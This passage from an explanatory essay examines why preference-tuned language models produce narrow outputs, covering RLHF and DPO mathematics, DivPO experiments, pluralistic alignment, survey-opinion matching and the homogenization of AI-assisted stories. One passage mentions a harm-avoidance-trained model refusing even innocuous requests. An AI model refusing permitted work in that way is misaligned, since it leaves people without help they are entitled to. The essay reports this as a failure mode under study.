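Zhang and colleagues call r_true the true usefulness of an answer and treat people's preference for familiar text as a distortion added to it. The mathematics doesn't require this interpretation. If people simply enjoy familiar text, the α term is part of an answer's value to them, and training sharpens the model's probabilities in the same way. Even a well-measured positive α therefore can't show that raters are making an error.

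We could tell that raters favour familiar text for the wrong reasons if their ratings conflicted with something they care about. Someone who rates a smooth false answer above an awkward true one would presumably change the rating on learning the facts. So would someone who accepted a false answer less critically because it fit what they already believed, another effect that Zhang and colleagues cite. But a person who laughs at a familiar pun has no such mistake to correct. Typicality bias is therefore most clearly a bias in factual answers, where variety often matters least. It is most like a simple preference in jokes and stories, where people complain most about the loss of variety.

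Raters also disagree. In the comparison of scientific passages, some clearly found the human-written versions more trustworthy and authentic, while others strongly favored the polished versions on both counts. A single α averages over these differences. Even if that average fairly summarized everyone's enjoyment, a model trained on it would serve some raters badly.

A base model's probabilities reflect how common a text is in its training data, but a text that is common there may be unfamiliar to a particular rater. The mugging joke may be all over the web and still be new to a rater, who then likes it because it is fresh. That rater's choice would raise the estimate of α even though it doesn't reflect a preference for familiar text. The joke would also stop being fresh once the model told it to everyone.

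Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the raters had a bias or a preference, because the user asked for something else. When researchers had GPT models imitate Walt Whitman, who rarely rhymed, most of the poems were in rhymed four-line stanzas. Even with 17 example poems in the prompt, only about a quarter departed from this form. One guess is that raters favored rhyme because it is easier to judge than free verse, and they may also have sincerely enjoyed it, but neither reason makes rhyme suitable when a user asks for Whitman's style.

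## Is a narrow range of outputs what people wanted?

Rhymed stanzas are a poor answer to a request for Whitman's style, even if raters liked them. Most requests are less specific, and for many of them a model that gives nearly the same answer every time may be doing what people wanted. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued this in forum comments on Conjecture's post about mode collapse and in later discussions of it.

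### Why one answer can be right

Christiano gives the example of a user who asks whether something is true when the model assigns it an 80% probability. A model that samples from the possible answers outputs "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" the rest of the time. Christiano thinks it should answer "Probably" every time. A user who asks once would then learn which answer is more likely and how uncertain it is. With the sampling model, the user would have to ask repeatedly to learn about the uncertainty.

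On this view, the loss of entropy is deliberate. Christiano called it "clearly true and intentional" and complained that nobody had explained why it was bad. People who use base models usually lower the temperature to get sensible text, which also narrows the output and causes other problems. They don't need to do this with a model that gives its best answer directly.

Christiano's argument helps explain some of Conjecture's examples. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there was no one answer, which is much the kind of fixed hedge he recommends. But his argument explains the constant verdict better than the constant wording, since nobody needs the same closing sentence every time.

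Christiano also listed exceptions. A user may want to pick a favorite from several outputs, and a system that takes a majority vote needs its samples to differ. He also doubted that text-davinci-002 was competent enough to say "Probably", and expected it to say "Yes" every time. If the 80% estimate is accurate, a model that always says "Yes" is right more often than the one that samples, but neither its individual answers nor their spread shows any doubt. Slocum and colleagues found that DPO made a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, which suggests that he was right to worry.

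He thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model and keep improving the tuned one until hardly anyone outside research needed the base model. The popularity of chat models doesn't establish that people want narrow outputs, because people may choose these models for their greater helpfulness and merely put up with the sameness.

"Intentional" also describes what developers aimed for, which may not be what every user wants. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had used human evaluations of factual accuracy to decide how far WebGPT, a question-answering model, could move from its reference model. People who judge single factual answers have no reason to reward variety. If OpenAI tuned its general assistants the same way, it would have applied a setting chosen for factual answers to stories as well. The commenter suggested showing evaluators three outputs from each model when the task is to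 generate story ideas.

### Could a narrow model be safer?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, go further and suggest that mode collapse might be desirable for safety. They consider using a powerful language model to predict what human researchers would write, for example about AI safety. A model that often writes things no human would is a bad and possibly dangerous tool for this.

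The argument depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining reduces KL(H‖M), where H is the distribution of human text and M is the model's. This divergence is large when the model gives too little probability to things people write. RLHF is closer to reducing KL(M‖H), which is large when the model writes things people wouldn't. Describing RLHF this way assumes that raters approve of a text roughly to the extent that a human might have written it.

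Suppose people open a story in four equally common ways. A wide-ranging model uses all four equally, but 1% of its output is text that no human would write. Its KL(H‖M) is 0.01, and its KL(M‖H) is infinite. A narrow model that always uses the same opening has an infinite KL(H‖M) and a KL(M‖H) of 1.39. The narrow model therefore scores much better on KL(M‖H), the measure that resembles RLHF.

But a model that uses all four openings and never writes the inhuman 1% scores zero on both measures, which is better than the narrow model. The safety benefit comes from removing inhuman text, and a model without such text can still tell a hundred different human jokes. The argument therefore supports a narrow model only if training can't remove the inhuman text without also removing good variety.

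Hubinger and colleagues also give an example of collapse that few users would want: a model trained to avoid harm that refuses even innocuous requests. They see collapse as a possible sign of other, more worrying differences between tuned and pretrained models, because the theory they rely on, which treats RLHF with a KL penalty as updating the pretrained model on evidence, doesn't predict it. But the same mathematics predicts severe narrowing at the low β that developers usually choose, so the narrowing is weaker evidence of something unexplained than they suggest. They don't think safety researchers need to work on mode collapse, since they expect capabilities researchers to fix it.

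### Ten story ideas

In his comments, Christiano also gave the best reply to his own argument. He pointed out that a reward for one output can't capture a preference about a set of outputs, such as wanting several different drafts to choose from.

Suppose a writer sends the same request ten times to collect ten story ideas. The model can produce 20 ideas, including one about a lighthouse keeper. Half of all people like the lighthouse idea, and 30% like each of the others. Raters compare two ideas at a time. They choose the one they like, and flip a coin if they like both or neither. The lighthouse idea wins 60% of its comparisons with any other idea, and comparisons between any two of the others split evenly.

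If the reference model gives all 20 ideas equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy makes the lighthouse (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as each of the others, so it appears in 75% of answers. Ten requests produce an average of 3.3 different ideas, compared with 8.0 from the reference model.

How much this hurts the writer depends on whether liking one idea makes them more or less likely to like another, which the comparisons don't measure. Suppose first that it doesn't. If all ten answers are the lighthouse, the writer has a 50% chance of finding an idea they like. With the trained model, the chance is about 76%. With the lighthouse and nine different rivals, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7⁹, or 98%.

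Suppose instead that 30% of writers like every idea, 20% like only the lighthouse, and half like none of them. The lighthouse still wins 60% of its comparisons, and the other pairs still split evenly. But variety no longer helps, because half of all writers find something they like whether they get ten different ideas or the lighthouse ten times.

Both populations would produce the same reward model and trained model, even though variety nearly doubles the chance of success in one population and has no effect on it in the other. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't distinguish the two populations unless the developers also recorded who made each one, but ratings of whole sets easily would. For a writer who asks only once, the lighthouse is the best answer in either population, so in that case training has reflected people's preferences faithfully.

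Pooled comparisons of single ideas therefore couldn't have recorded a preference for variety if people had one, though this doesn't prove that they do. The limit applies to separate requests, such as ten clicks on a "regenerate" button, but not to a list of ten ideas in one message, because a rater can mark the list down for repetition.

Christiano expected that a model trained in the usual way would eventually learn to randomize sensibly, but thought this might take orders of magnitude more labels. Presumably raters would have to keep marking down whichever output had become too common. He thought OpenAI should want to fix the problem and should prioritize it according to how often customers cared.

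### Numbers that nobody preferred

Scoring answers one at a time can miss a lack of diversity. When a user asks for a random whole number between 0 and 100, a rater has no reason to mark down 97. But a model that returns 97 every time isn't giving the user the random number they asked for.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without a reward model, so a reward model can't explain its skew toward 97. A 2026 study by Jacobs, included in the *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* reading list, found that ChatGPT's picks between 1 and 100 still aren't uniform. People don't choose numbers uniformly either, so a mild skew could be faithful imitation, but a near-certain 97 couldn't be, because different people choose different numbers.

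Christiano suspected that the range of outputs narrows because fine-tuning teaches a model to give its most likely answer wherever it can. For most requests, that answer is also the one most likely to be correct or reasonable, but the habit carries over to requests that call for something else. He compared the effect to scaling up all the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. Suppose a model choosing among 101 numbers gives 97 a 2% chance and each of the others 0.98%. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the chance of 97 to 93%.

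The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-002 doesn't quite fit this account. Davinci gave 42 more often than any other number, so scaling up its scores would have made 42 the dominant answer. But the comparison isn't a fair test, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from a different model, code-davinci-002.

If Christiano is right, the range of random numbers narrowed as a side effect of a habit that serves people well on other requests. The usual explanations, that training reflected a preference or exploited a faulty reward, then don't fit well, because nobody preferred 97 and no reward favored it.

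Another commenter blamed the use of one overall rating in RLHF. Answers can be good in different ways. One story idea might be the funniest and another the most original, while a third comes second on both. If the third wins the overall vote, the model may rarely suggest the other two. The commenter predicted that models would collapse less if raters judged qualities such as interest and accuracy separately, and if training imitated the resulting range of goals instead of maximizing one score.

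Christiano agreed that a base model does something like choosing a goal at random and pursuing it, but he didn't think this was a good way to serve people with different goals. He would rather let users choose the goal, or have the model pursue a combination of several. Letting users choose works for a writer who knows they want something funny, but less well for one who is browsing because they don't yet know what they want. A further reply pointed out that the single verdict also can't explain the random numbers, because no goal makes 97 the best random number.

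Another proposal is to label each training example with the rater who wrote it. Suppose 100 raters each roll a die to answer a request for a random number, and the model memorizes each rater's answer. If a user then asks for the answer of "rater 101", who doesn't exist, the model has no answer to recall. It has learned only that raters' numbers are spread evenly, so it should choose each number with equal probability. For another number, the user could ask for rater 102. The proposal included no experiment, but it would let a model learn from people who disagree without settling on one person's answer.

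### Training that asks for variety

If outputs had to be narrow in range to be good, training for variety should make them worse. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DivPO, a method that changes which answers DPO learns from.

A common way to prepare data for DPO is to draw many answers from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO instead prefers the most unusual answer among those that score near the top, and rejects the most ordinary one among those that score near the bottom. "Near" means within a margin, ρ, set as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 20%, any answer that scores 8 or more can be the preferred one. If an idea about a lighthouse scores 10 and a rarer idea about a beekeeper scores 8.5, DPO trains the model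 to prefer the lighthouse idea, while DivPO trains it to prefer the beekeeper idea.

When ρ is zero, the method is ordinary DPO. The training objective is the same at every ρ, so only the choice of pairs favors variety. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of "unusual": low probability under the model, rare words, and the judgment of another language model.

The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The first task was to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. Each model produced 10,000 outputs. The counts in the table are the published percentages multiplied by the number of valid outputs. The "online" versions keep generating new answers to learn from as they train.

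| Model | Valid outputs | Different names | Different cities | Different occupations | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 4,551 | 1,390 | 630 | 1,270 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | 255 | 74 | 38 | 0.140 |
| DPO | 9,925 | 2,280 | 1,040 | 2,770 | 0.142 |
| Online DPO | 9,999 | 1,160 | 320 | 1,080 | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO (rare words) | 9,980 | 5,190 | 4,530 | 6,490 | 0.141 |

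GPT-4o invented 10,000 people with only 38 occupations among them, even though the prompt asked for a random person. Online DPO gives better evidence about causes because its training reward was 1 for any valid output and 0 for anything else, so it never favored one name over another. Even so, the trained model produced fewer different names than the original Llama, despite producing more than twice as many valid outputs. As with the random numbers, no preference explains this narrowing. Online training is especially prone to it because the model learns from its own outputs, so as they become narrower, its training examples do too.

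Lanchantin and colleagues measure diversity by dividing the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. Averaged over the three attributes, this gives 54.1% for online DivPO and 8.5% for online DPO. The abstract reports this as 45.6% more diversity, but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, and DivPO's score is more than six times DPO's. The measure also overstates the original Llama's diversity, because values repeat more often as a sample grows and Llama had less than half as many valid outputs as the trained models.

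More varied outputs don't necessarily match the request better, either. A real random sample of 10,000 people would probably contain far fewer than 6,490 different occupations. DivPO rewards rare outputs whether or not they are realistic, so it could produce more variety than a real sample would have.

The second task was to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the DivPO model used 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model, and its reward-model score was 6.4% lower. The DivPO model beat the original Llama on both variety and score. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, most often "witness" and "global". The DivPO model's lists contained 58, with the same average score.

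The 74.6% increase comes from these lists, although the abstract describes it as an increase in story diversity. When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama write a one-paragraph story from each list, the gain was much smaller. A set of 16 stories used an average of 814 different words with DivPO's lists and 708 with DPO's, an increase of 15%. The score fell from 0.1638 to 0.1600. Stories can use different words and still share a plot, so even the 15% may overstate how much the stories varied.

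The results weaken the argument that the popularity of narrow chat models shows people want narrow outputs. A developer can get more variety than DPO gives with little loss of reward, so people who choose a narrow model may not be choosing it for its narrowness. But the reward model scores one answer at a time, so its scores don't measure whether anyone would prefer DivPO's set of ten stories to DPO's.

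### Which set would people choose?

There is little direct evidence on whether people wanted a narrow range of outputs. Researchers have often asked people whether outputs differ, but seldom which set of outputs they prefer. Zhang et al. and Jain et al. asked people only whether outputs differed, and people can notice a difference without caring about it. The judge that favored the tuned models' stories was a language model. Neither kind of result tests the claim that people are content with a narrow set.

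A decisive experiment would start with two models that differ in variety but not in the quality of single outputs. Researchers could train them from the same starting point, one with DPO and one with DivPO at a small ρ. They would first show people one output from each model and adjust the training until people chose each about equally often. Without this step, a preference for one model's sets of outputs might only reflect better individual outputs.

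Other participants would then compare sets of three or ten outputs, without knowing which model wrote them. The instructions shouldn't mention variety, since that would tell people what to look for. Each participant would have a task, such as choosing a story idea and writing its first page, so the researchers could also record whether the set contained an idea the participant wanted to use. About 800 independent comparisons would be enough to detect a 55-to-45 preference four times in five.

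If training has faithfully reflected what people want, their choices between the two models should split evenly for sets of ten, as they do for single outputs, or shift toward the narrow model. If people also care about the range of outputs, which the usual comparisons miss, they should choose the varied model more often as the sets get larger. Questions with one right answer would serve as a check, because the varied set should lose on them.

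The researchers should also let people use both models for a few weeks and then choose one to keep. This matters because someone who asks for one bedtime story a night never sees ten side by side, and may not notice the lighthouse until it has come up several times. Developers could get a rougher answer sooner by counting in their own records how often users reject a story or joke and ask for a different one, and how often the replacement is the same.

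## Whose opinions are lost when outputs narrow?

A writer who never sees one story idea can usually use another. With opinions, which ones are missing matters more, because the same people's views may be left out on question after question. Measures of variety can't detect this because they show how much the range of views has narrowed, not which views are missing.

### Three ways to represent many views

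*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. The earlier example of income inequality, where 55% of people favor a higher minimum wage, can show what each kind requires. We can suppose that the rest favor higher taxes on the rich (20%), more spending on schools (15%) or less regulation of business (10%).

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers in one reply. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it. Here the reply would cover all four policies.

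Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully from any permitted perspective the user names. If a user asks for a free-market economist's view, the model should make a good case for less regulation.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. Of the replies to 100 separate requests, about 55 would recommend a higher minimum wage and about 10 would recommend less regulation.

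A model can have one kind without the others. A model that gives the same four-policy reply every time is still fully Overton pluralistic. Lake and colleagues describe the effect of tuning as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. A model that recommends the minimum wage by default may still argue for any of the other policies on request.

### What a diversity score leaves out

Suppose a model swaps the largest and smallest shares, recommending less regulation 55% of the time and a higher minimum wage 10% of the time. Two of its answers then match with probability 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 37.5%, the same as for the population. Its collision ratio is therefore 1, even though its most common answer is the one that people choose least. Its entropy and number of distinct answers would also equal the population's.

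Finding out what is missing requires comparing a model's answers with people's answers one by one. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) did this for unusual uses of everyday objects, lists of unrelated words and Harry Potter fan fiction. It counted a human response as covered if at least one model output was close to it in meaning. Five open models covered 35% to 47% of the human responses on average, depending on the task, while a second group of human responses of the same size covered about 89%. The models' outputs rarely fell outside the range of human responses, and did so less often than the second group's responses. They clustered near the center of that range and missed the less typical responses most.

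In the fan fiction, the passages that one model covered were more likely to have characters, settings and dialogue from the Harry Potter books, while those it missed were more likely to have characters from outside that universe or to be written in fragments. We can learn much more from this than from a low diversity score about which writers a model leaves out. But Yang and colleagues tested only tuned models, so they can't say how much of the gap comes from tuning, and none of their tasks asked for opinions.

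### How a strong need can lose to a mild preference

Preference data usually doesn't record who made each choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

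To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of the users have high incomes and that all students measure usefulness on the same scale.

| Answer | Usefulness, high-income | Usefulness, low-income | Average usefulness | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

The grant answer is the most useful on average, but it wins the fewest comparisons because four students in five prefer either alternative to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by the last column, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Training with a low β then makes the model almost certain to give the answer the majority ranks highest.

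More comparisons wouldn't help, because low-income students would make the same choices if the grant answer were worth 200 to them instead of 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone if the hidden context is unknown.

Numerical ratings would capture the strength of a preference only if people used the scale in the same way. They would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. If a small group badly wanted the chatbot to insult its rivals, the Borda count would rightly ignore the strength of that preference. Pooling does no harm if raters disagree only because of random errors that affect every answer alike, since the reward model's ranking then generally matches the ranking by average usefulness.

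Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They tried it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that their raters are applying different standards.

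It is less clear what developers should do next. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest judging each answer by the low end of its range. In another version, a standard reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time, and this approach cut that to 13%. But it would also count against the grant answer, which most students find the least useful of the three, so detecting disagreement doesn't necessarily protect the minority.

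### Which opinions tuned models express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurements in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and gave them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and near misses, such as "a fair amount" for "a great deal", lower the score less than opposite answers do.

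The outputs of OpenAI's base models were closest to the opinions of moderate and lower-income groups, while those of its tuned models were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
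| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched all of these groups less well, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and no group is that united. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, more uniform than among Democrats. But the match fell about twice as far for very conservative people as for liberals, and a diversity score would not have shown that difference.

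The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-003 probably came from a different base model. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning doesn't always produce the lean. The raters may partly explain it. OpenAI had described the raters for a related model as mostly young and college-educated, with almost none aged 65 or over. People over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI hadn't published who rated its commercial models.

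These models are long out of date, but *POW* (2025) found that most of the newer models it tested still gave left-leaning, liberal answers by default.

Sorensen and colleagues ran a similar test with survey answers from the United States and Japan, measuring distance on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, tuning increased the distance from Americans from 0.37 to 0.53 and from Japanese people from 0.40 to 0.55. The two countries were only 0.26 apart. Tuning therefore moved the model away from both countries' opinions rather than from one toward the other, as would happen if its answers became concentrated on a few options while people in each country stayed divided.

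Outputs can have the right overall spread and still lose the differences between individuals. Suppose two people are each asked twice which color they associate with optimism. If one answers yellow both times and the other answers blue both times, they hold different associations. If each answers yellow once and blue once, the pooled answers are the same as in the first case, but the two people don't differ.

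In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used this distinction to test whether models can simulate a varied population. They compared five preference-tuned models with counterparts, most of which had only instruction tuning. Each model played 150 people, who each gave two colors for each of 199 words. Their score measures how much the variation between individuals differs from the variation within one individual. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, so most of the shortfall probably has other causes. A second task asked which animals or politicians were most alike, and the researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of the same thing. Preference tuning lowered that probability by about 8 percentage points.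 The Gemma models were a partial exception in both tasks.

Describing each simulated person's race, gender, age, hometown and job increased output variety less than adding irrelevant or scrambled sentences did. The models were small and the tasks simple, but the result gives reason to doubt that a list of demographic facts is enough to make a model respond as different people would.

### Who rates, and how developers combine the ratings

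Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the influence of raters directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

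Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's, but only by 0.035 on the study's scale. Training on all the ratings together lowered toxicity by 0.242. Members of each group also disagreed a lot with each other, so a model trained on "women's preferences" is still trained on conflicting views.

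The method of combining ratings made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it by 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that developers should preserve it. However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all (0.229 against 0.242), even though the average is the same whether everyone chooses the middle of the scale or half choose each end. The benefit may come from recording how strongly people felt rather than from preserving their disagreement.

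The outcome in these comparisons was also toxicity, as scored by a language model. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the model expresses more viewpoints, and someone who disagrees about what counts as toxic might not consider the lower score an improvement.

### A narrow default or a lost ability

A model that favors one view by default may still be able to argue for the others. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured a model's default view separately from its ability to argue for other views. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The questions covered six cultural values, and for each value the researchers trained two copies of a model, one toward each side.

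They then tested the copies on new questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to, so a model that always chose its trained side would score zero. They also tested whether the model could recognize which answer expressed which side. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 with SFT, and results from a second experiment on political questions that divide very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

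| Questions and stage | Chooses trained side by default | Follows both sides on request | Recognizes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| Everyday, after one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| Everyday, after recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| Political, before training | 50% | 46% | 13% |
| Political, after one-sided training | 93% | 31% | 33% |
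| Political, after recognition training | 90% | 66% | 64% |

The 50% figures are averages over copies trained toward opposite sides. The original model gave the liberal answer to the political questions 82% of the time.

One-sided training removed nearly all of a model's ability to choose the other answer to everyday questions on request. Dierking and colleagues then trained the model only to identify which answer expressed which view. Afterward, it could again choose the other answer when asked, and it mostly kept its default. Developers may therefore be able to restore access to other views without giving up the default they want.

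But the multiple-choice results overstate the loss. When the models answered in their own words, their score for arguing against their training fell only from 6.28 to 5.12, on a scale where 7 means fully following the instruction and 4 means ignoring it. The political results were also milder. In those tests, the models became better at recognizing views but less steerable, so failing to recognize a view can't be the only reason a model stops expressing it.

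RLHF had similar effects. With a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the model chose the trained side 92% of the time when the preference labels were unanimous and 93% when a quarter of them favored the other side, so this minority had no visible effect on the model's default in this setup. When the labels were split 55/45, the model chose the trained side 70% of the time.

Dierking and colleagues trained on one side to isolate its effect, whereas commercial training combines many goals. Commercial models differ widely in which views they will express. *POW* asked models to play different political roles and measured how much of the political spectrum they covered. DeepSeek-R1 covered 1%, the Llama models up to 50%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 67%. Coverage also grew across successive Llama and Gemini models. These models are no longer recent, but the differences suggest that developers have considerable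 control over how steerable a tuned model is.

### Should a model mirror the population?

The case for distributional pluralism is strongest when a user wants to simulate a population, for example to pilot a survey. A simulated public in which everyone favors a higher minimum wage is useless for that purpose. Even then, the model doesn't have to vary its answers, because it can describe the distribution of opinions instead. In the survey test described earlier, GPT-4o was more accurate when it described the distribution than when it played 100 people one at a time.

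For ordinary questions, mirroring serves the individual user badly. Christiano's objection to sampling applies here too, because someone who asks once gets one answer and can't tell how many people share it. If 30% of people believe something false, 30% of the users who ask a model that mirrors them will get the false answer. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that mirroring would repeat common but harmful views, and suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers. Someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable, so the population's proportions no longer determine the answers on their own.

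It is also unclear whose distribution of opinions a general assistant should copy, since a model used in both the United States and Japan can't match both publics. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) observes that studies comparing models with public opinion don't argue that the public's distribution is neutral. Santurkar and colleagues say that exactly matching the US population may be undesirable, and they present their scores as a way to find problems rather than a target for training.

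A better argument for mirroring is that other views may become harder to encounter if every user gets the majority's view. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that addresses this without making a model give a different view each time someone repeats a question. Developers choose a target mix of views, which they would still have to justify, and training pushes the model toward that mix across all the questions that involve a particular value. In theory, the method changes how often each view appears but not how the model expresses it. If ordinary RLHF would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, a correction that weights the two splits equally gives about 91/9. In two preliminary experiments, the method moved the model closer to its target on one value while a reward pushed it toward one side of another value.

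Giving the range of views in each answer avoids most of these problems. The user learns that people disagree, and the model can explain how much support each view has. Tuned models don't yet do this well. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 60 questions with about 1,200 Americans. They grouped the participants' opinions into clusters and measured the share of clusters that each answer represented. The models averaged between 35% and 41%. Tuned answers may contain more views than single base-model answers, as Lake and colleagues found, but they still leave out many views that people hold.

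A perfect score may not be the right goal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less, and that longer answers are harder to read. Presenting weak and strong positions as equals can create a false balance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the set of acceptable views depends on who proposed and judged them. The approach doesn't suit stories or poems, for the reason given earlier.

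Letting users steer outputs works for both poetry and policy, and it respects people who want help with their own position. But users have to know which alternatives to ask for. In tests by Santurkar and colleagues, most models matched a group somewhat better when prompted to answer as its members, but they still matched some groups better than others. Broad labels can also produce stereotypes, because people who share a religion or a party don't all think alike.

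Adapting to a user can also narrow the range of views a model presents. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. This is fine if the user asked for arguments on one side, but it is a loss if they mentioned voting Republican in passing and then asked what economists think about inequality.

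A general assistant therefore has little reason to vary its answers to match the spread of opinion in a population, unless it is simulating that population. On contested questions, it should usually give the main views and say how well supported each one is, and it should be able to argue for any of them if asked. By this standard, an assistant can give the same balanced answer every time, but it fails if it leaves a reasonable view out of every answer or cannot express that view when asked.

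### When better pooling would bring a view back

Some viewpoints are lost because the reward is wrong. In the Pell Grant example, a reward model given each student's income could rank the grant answer first for the students who need it, and the chatbot could ask about income before giving advice. Low-income students lose out because the pooled score misrepresents what they want, so this is proxy exploitation. Having too few raters over 65 would be a different fault, because even a perfect rule for combining ratings can't recover opinions that nobody collected.

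The inequality example can go wrong without either fault. Even if the raters represent the population, care equally about the question and produce a reward that reflects their split exactly, the earlier calculation showed that the optimal model at a low β recommends the minimum wage almost every time, so more accurate pooling wouldn't help. If the model also fails to mention the other policies or can't argue for them, the loss is a pluralism failure in its own right. Better information about each user would sometimes help, but a user who hasn't formed an opinion has no preferred policy for the model to infer.

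The SFT experiments by Dierking and colleagues show that steerability can fall without any pooled reward. After they trained the model to give one side's answers, it became worse at giving the other side's on request. Commercial SFT data is much less one-sided, so the loss from it may be smaller, but changing how developers combine raters' votes wouldn't address that loss.

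## What happens when many people use the same few models?

Suppose a model gives a writer ten different story ideas on request. If a million writers ask and all get the same ten, each has a varied set to choose from, but readers will end up with ten kinds of story. The model has met every writer's preferences, including any about the set of ideas as a whole, but the lack of variety across writers harms readers and anyone else who benefits when other people think differently.

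This argument depends on two claims. The first is that AI help improves each person's work but makes everyone's work more alike. The second is that the harm from this similarity outweighs the benefit of the improvement. Experiments support the first claim fairly well, but the second is much harder to establish.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used GPT-4.

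Stories from the group with five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness here meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. Those who had scored high wrote well-rated stories with or without help.

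The aided stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. Unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points on this measure, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Unaided stories scored about 83 against AI ideas their writers had never seen, so most of the scale goes unused, as it did with models' answers to the same prompt.

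Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Their evidence shows only part of such a dilemma, because raters scored each story separately and did not judge whether a collection of stories written with AI help was worse to read than a collection written without it.

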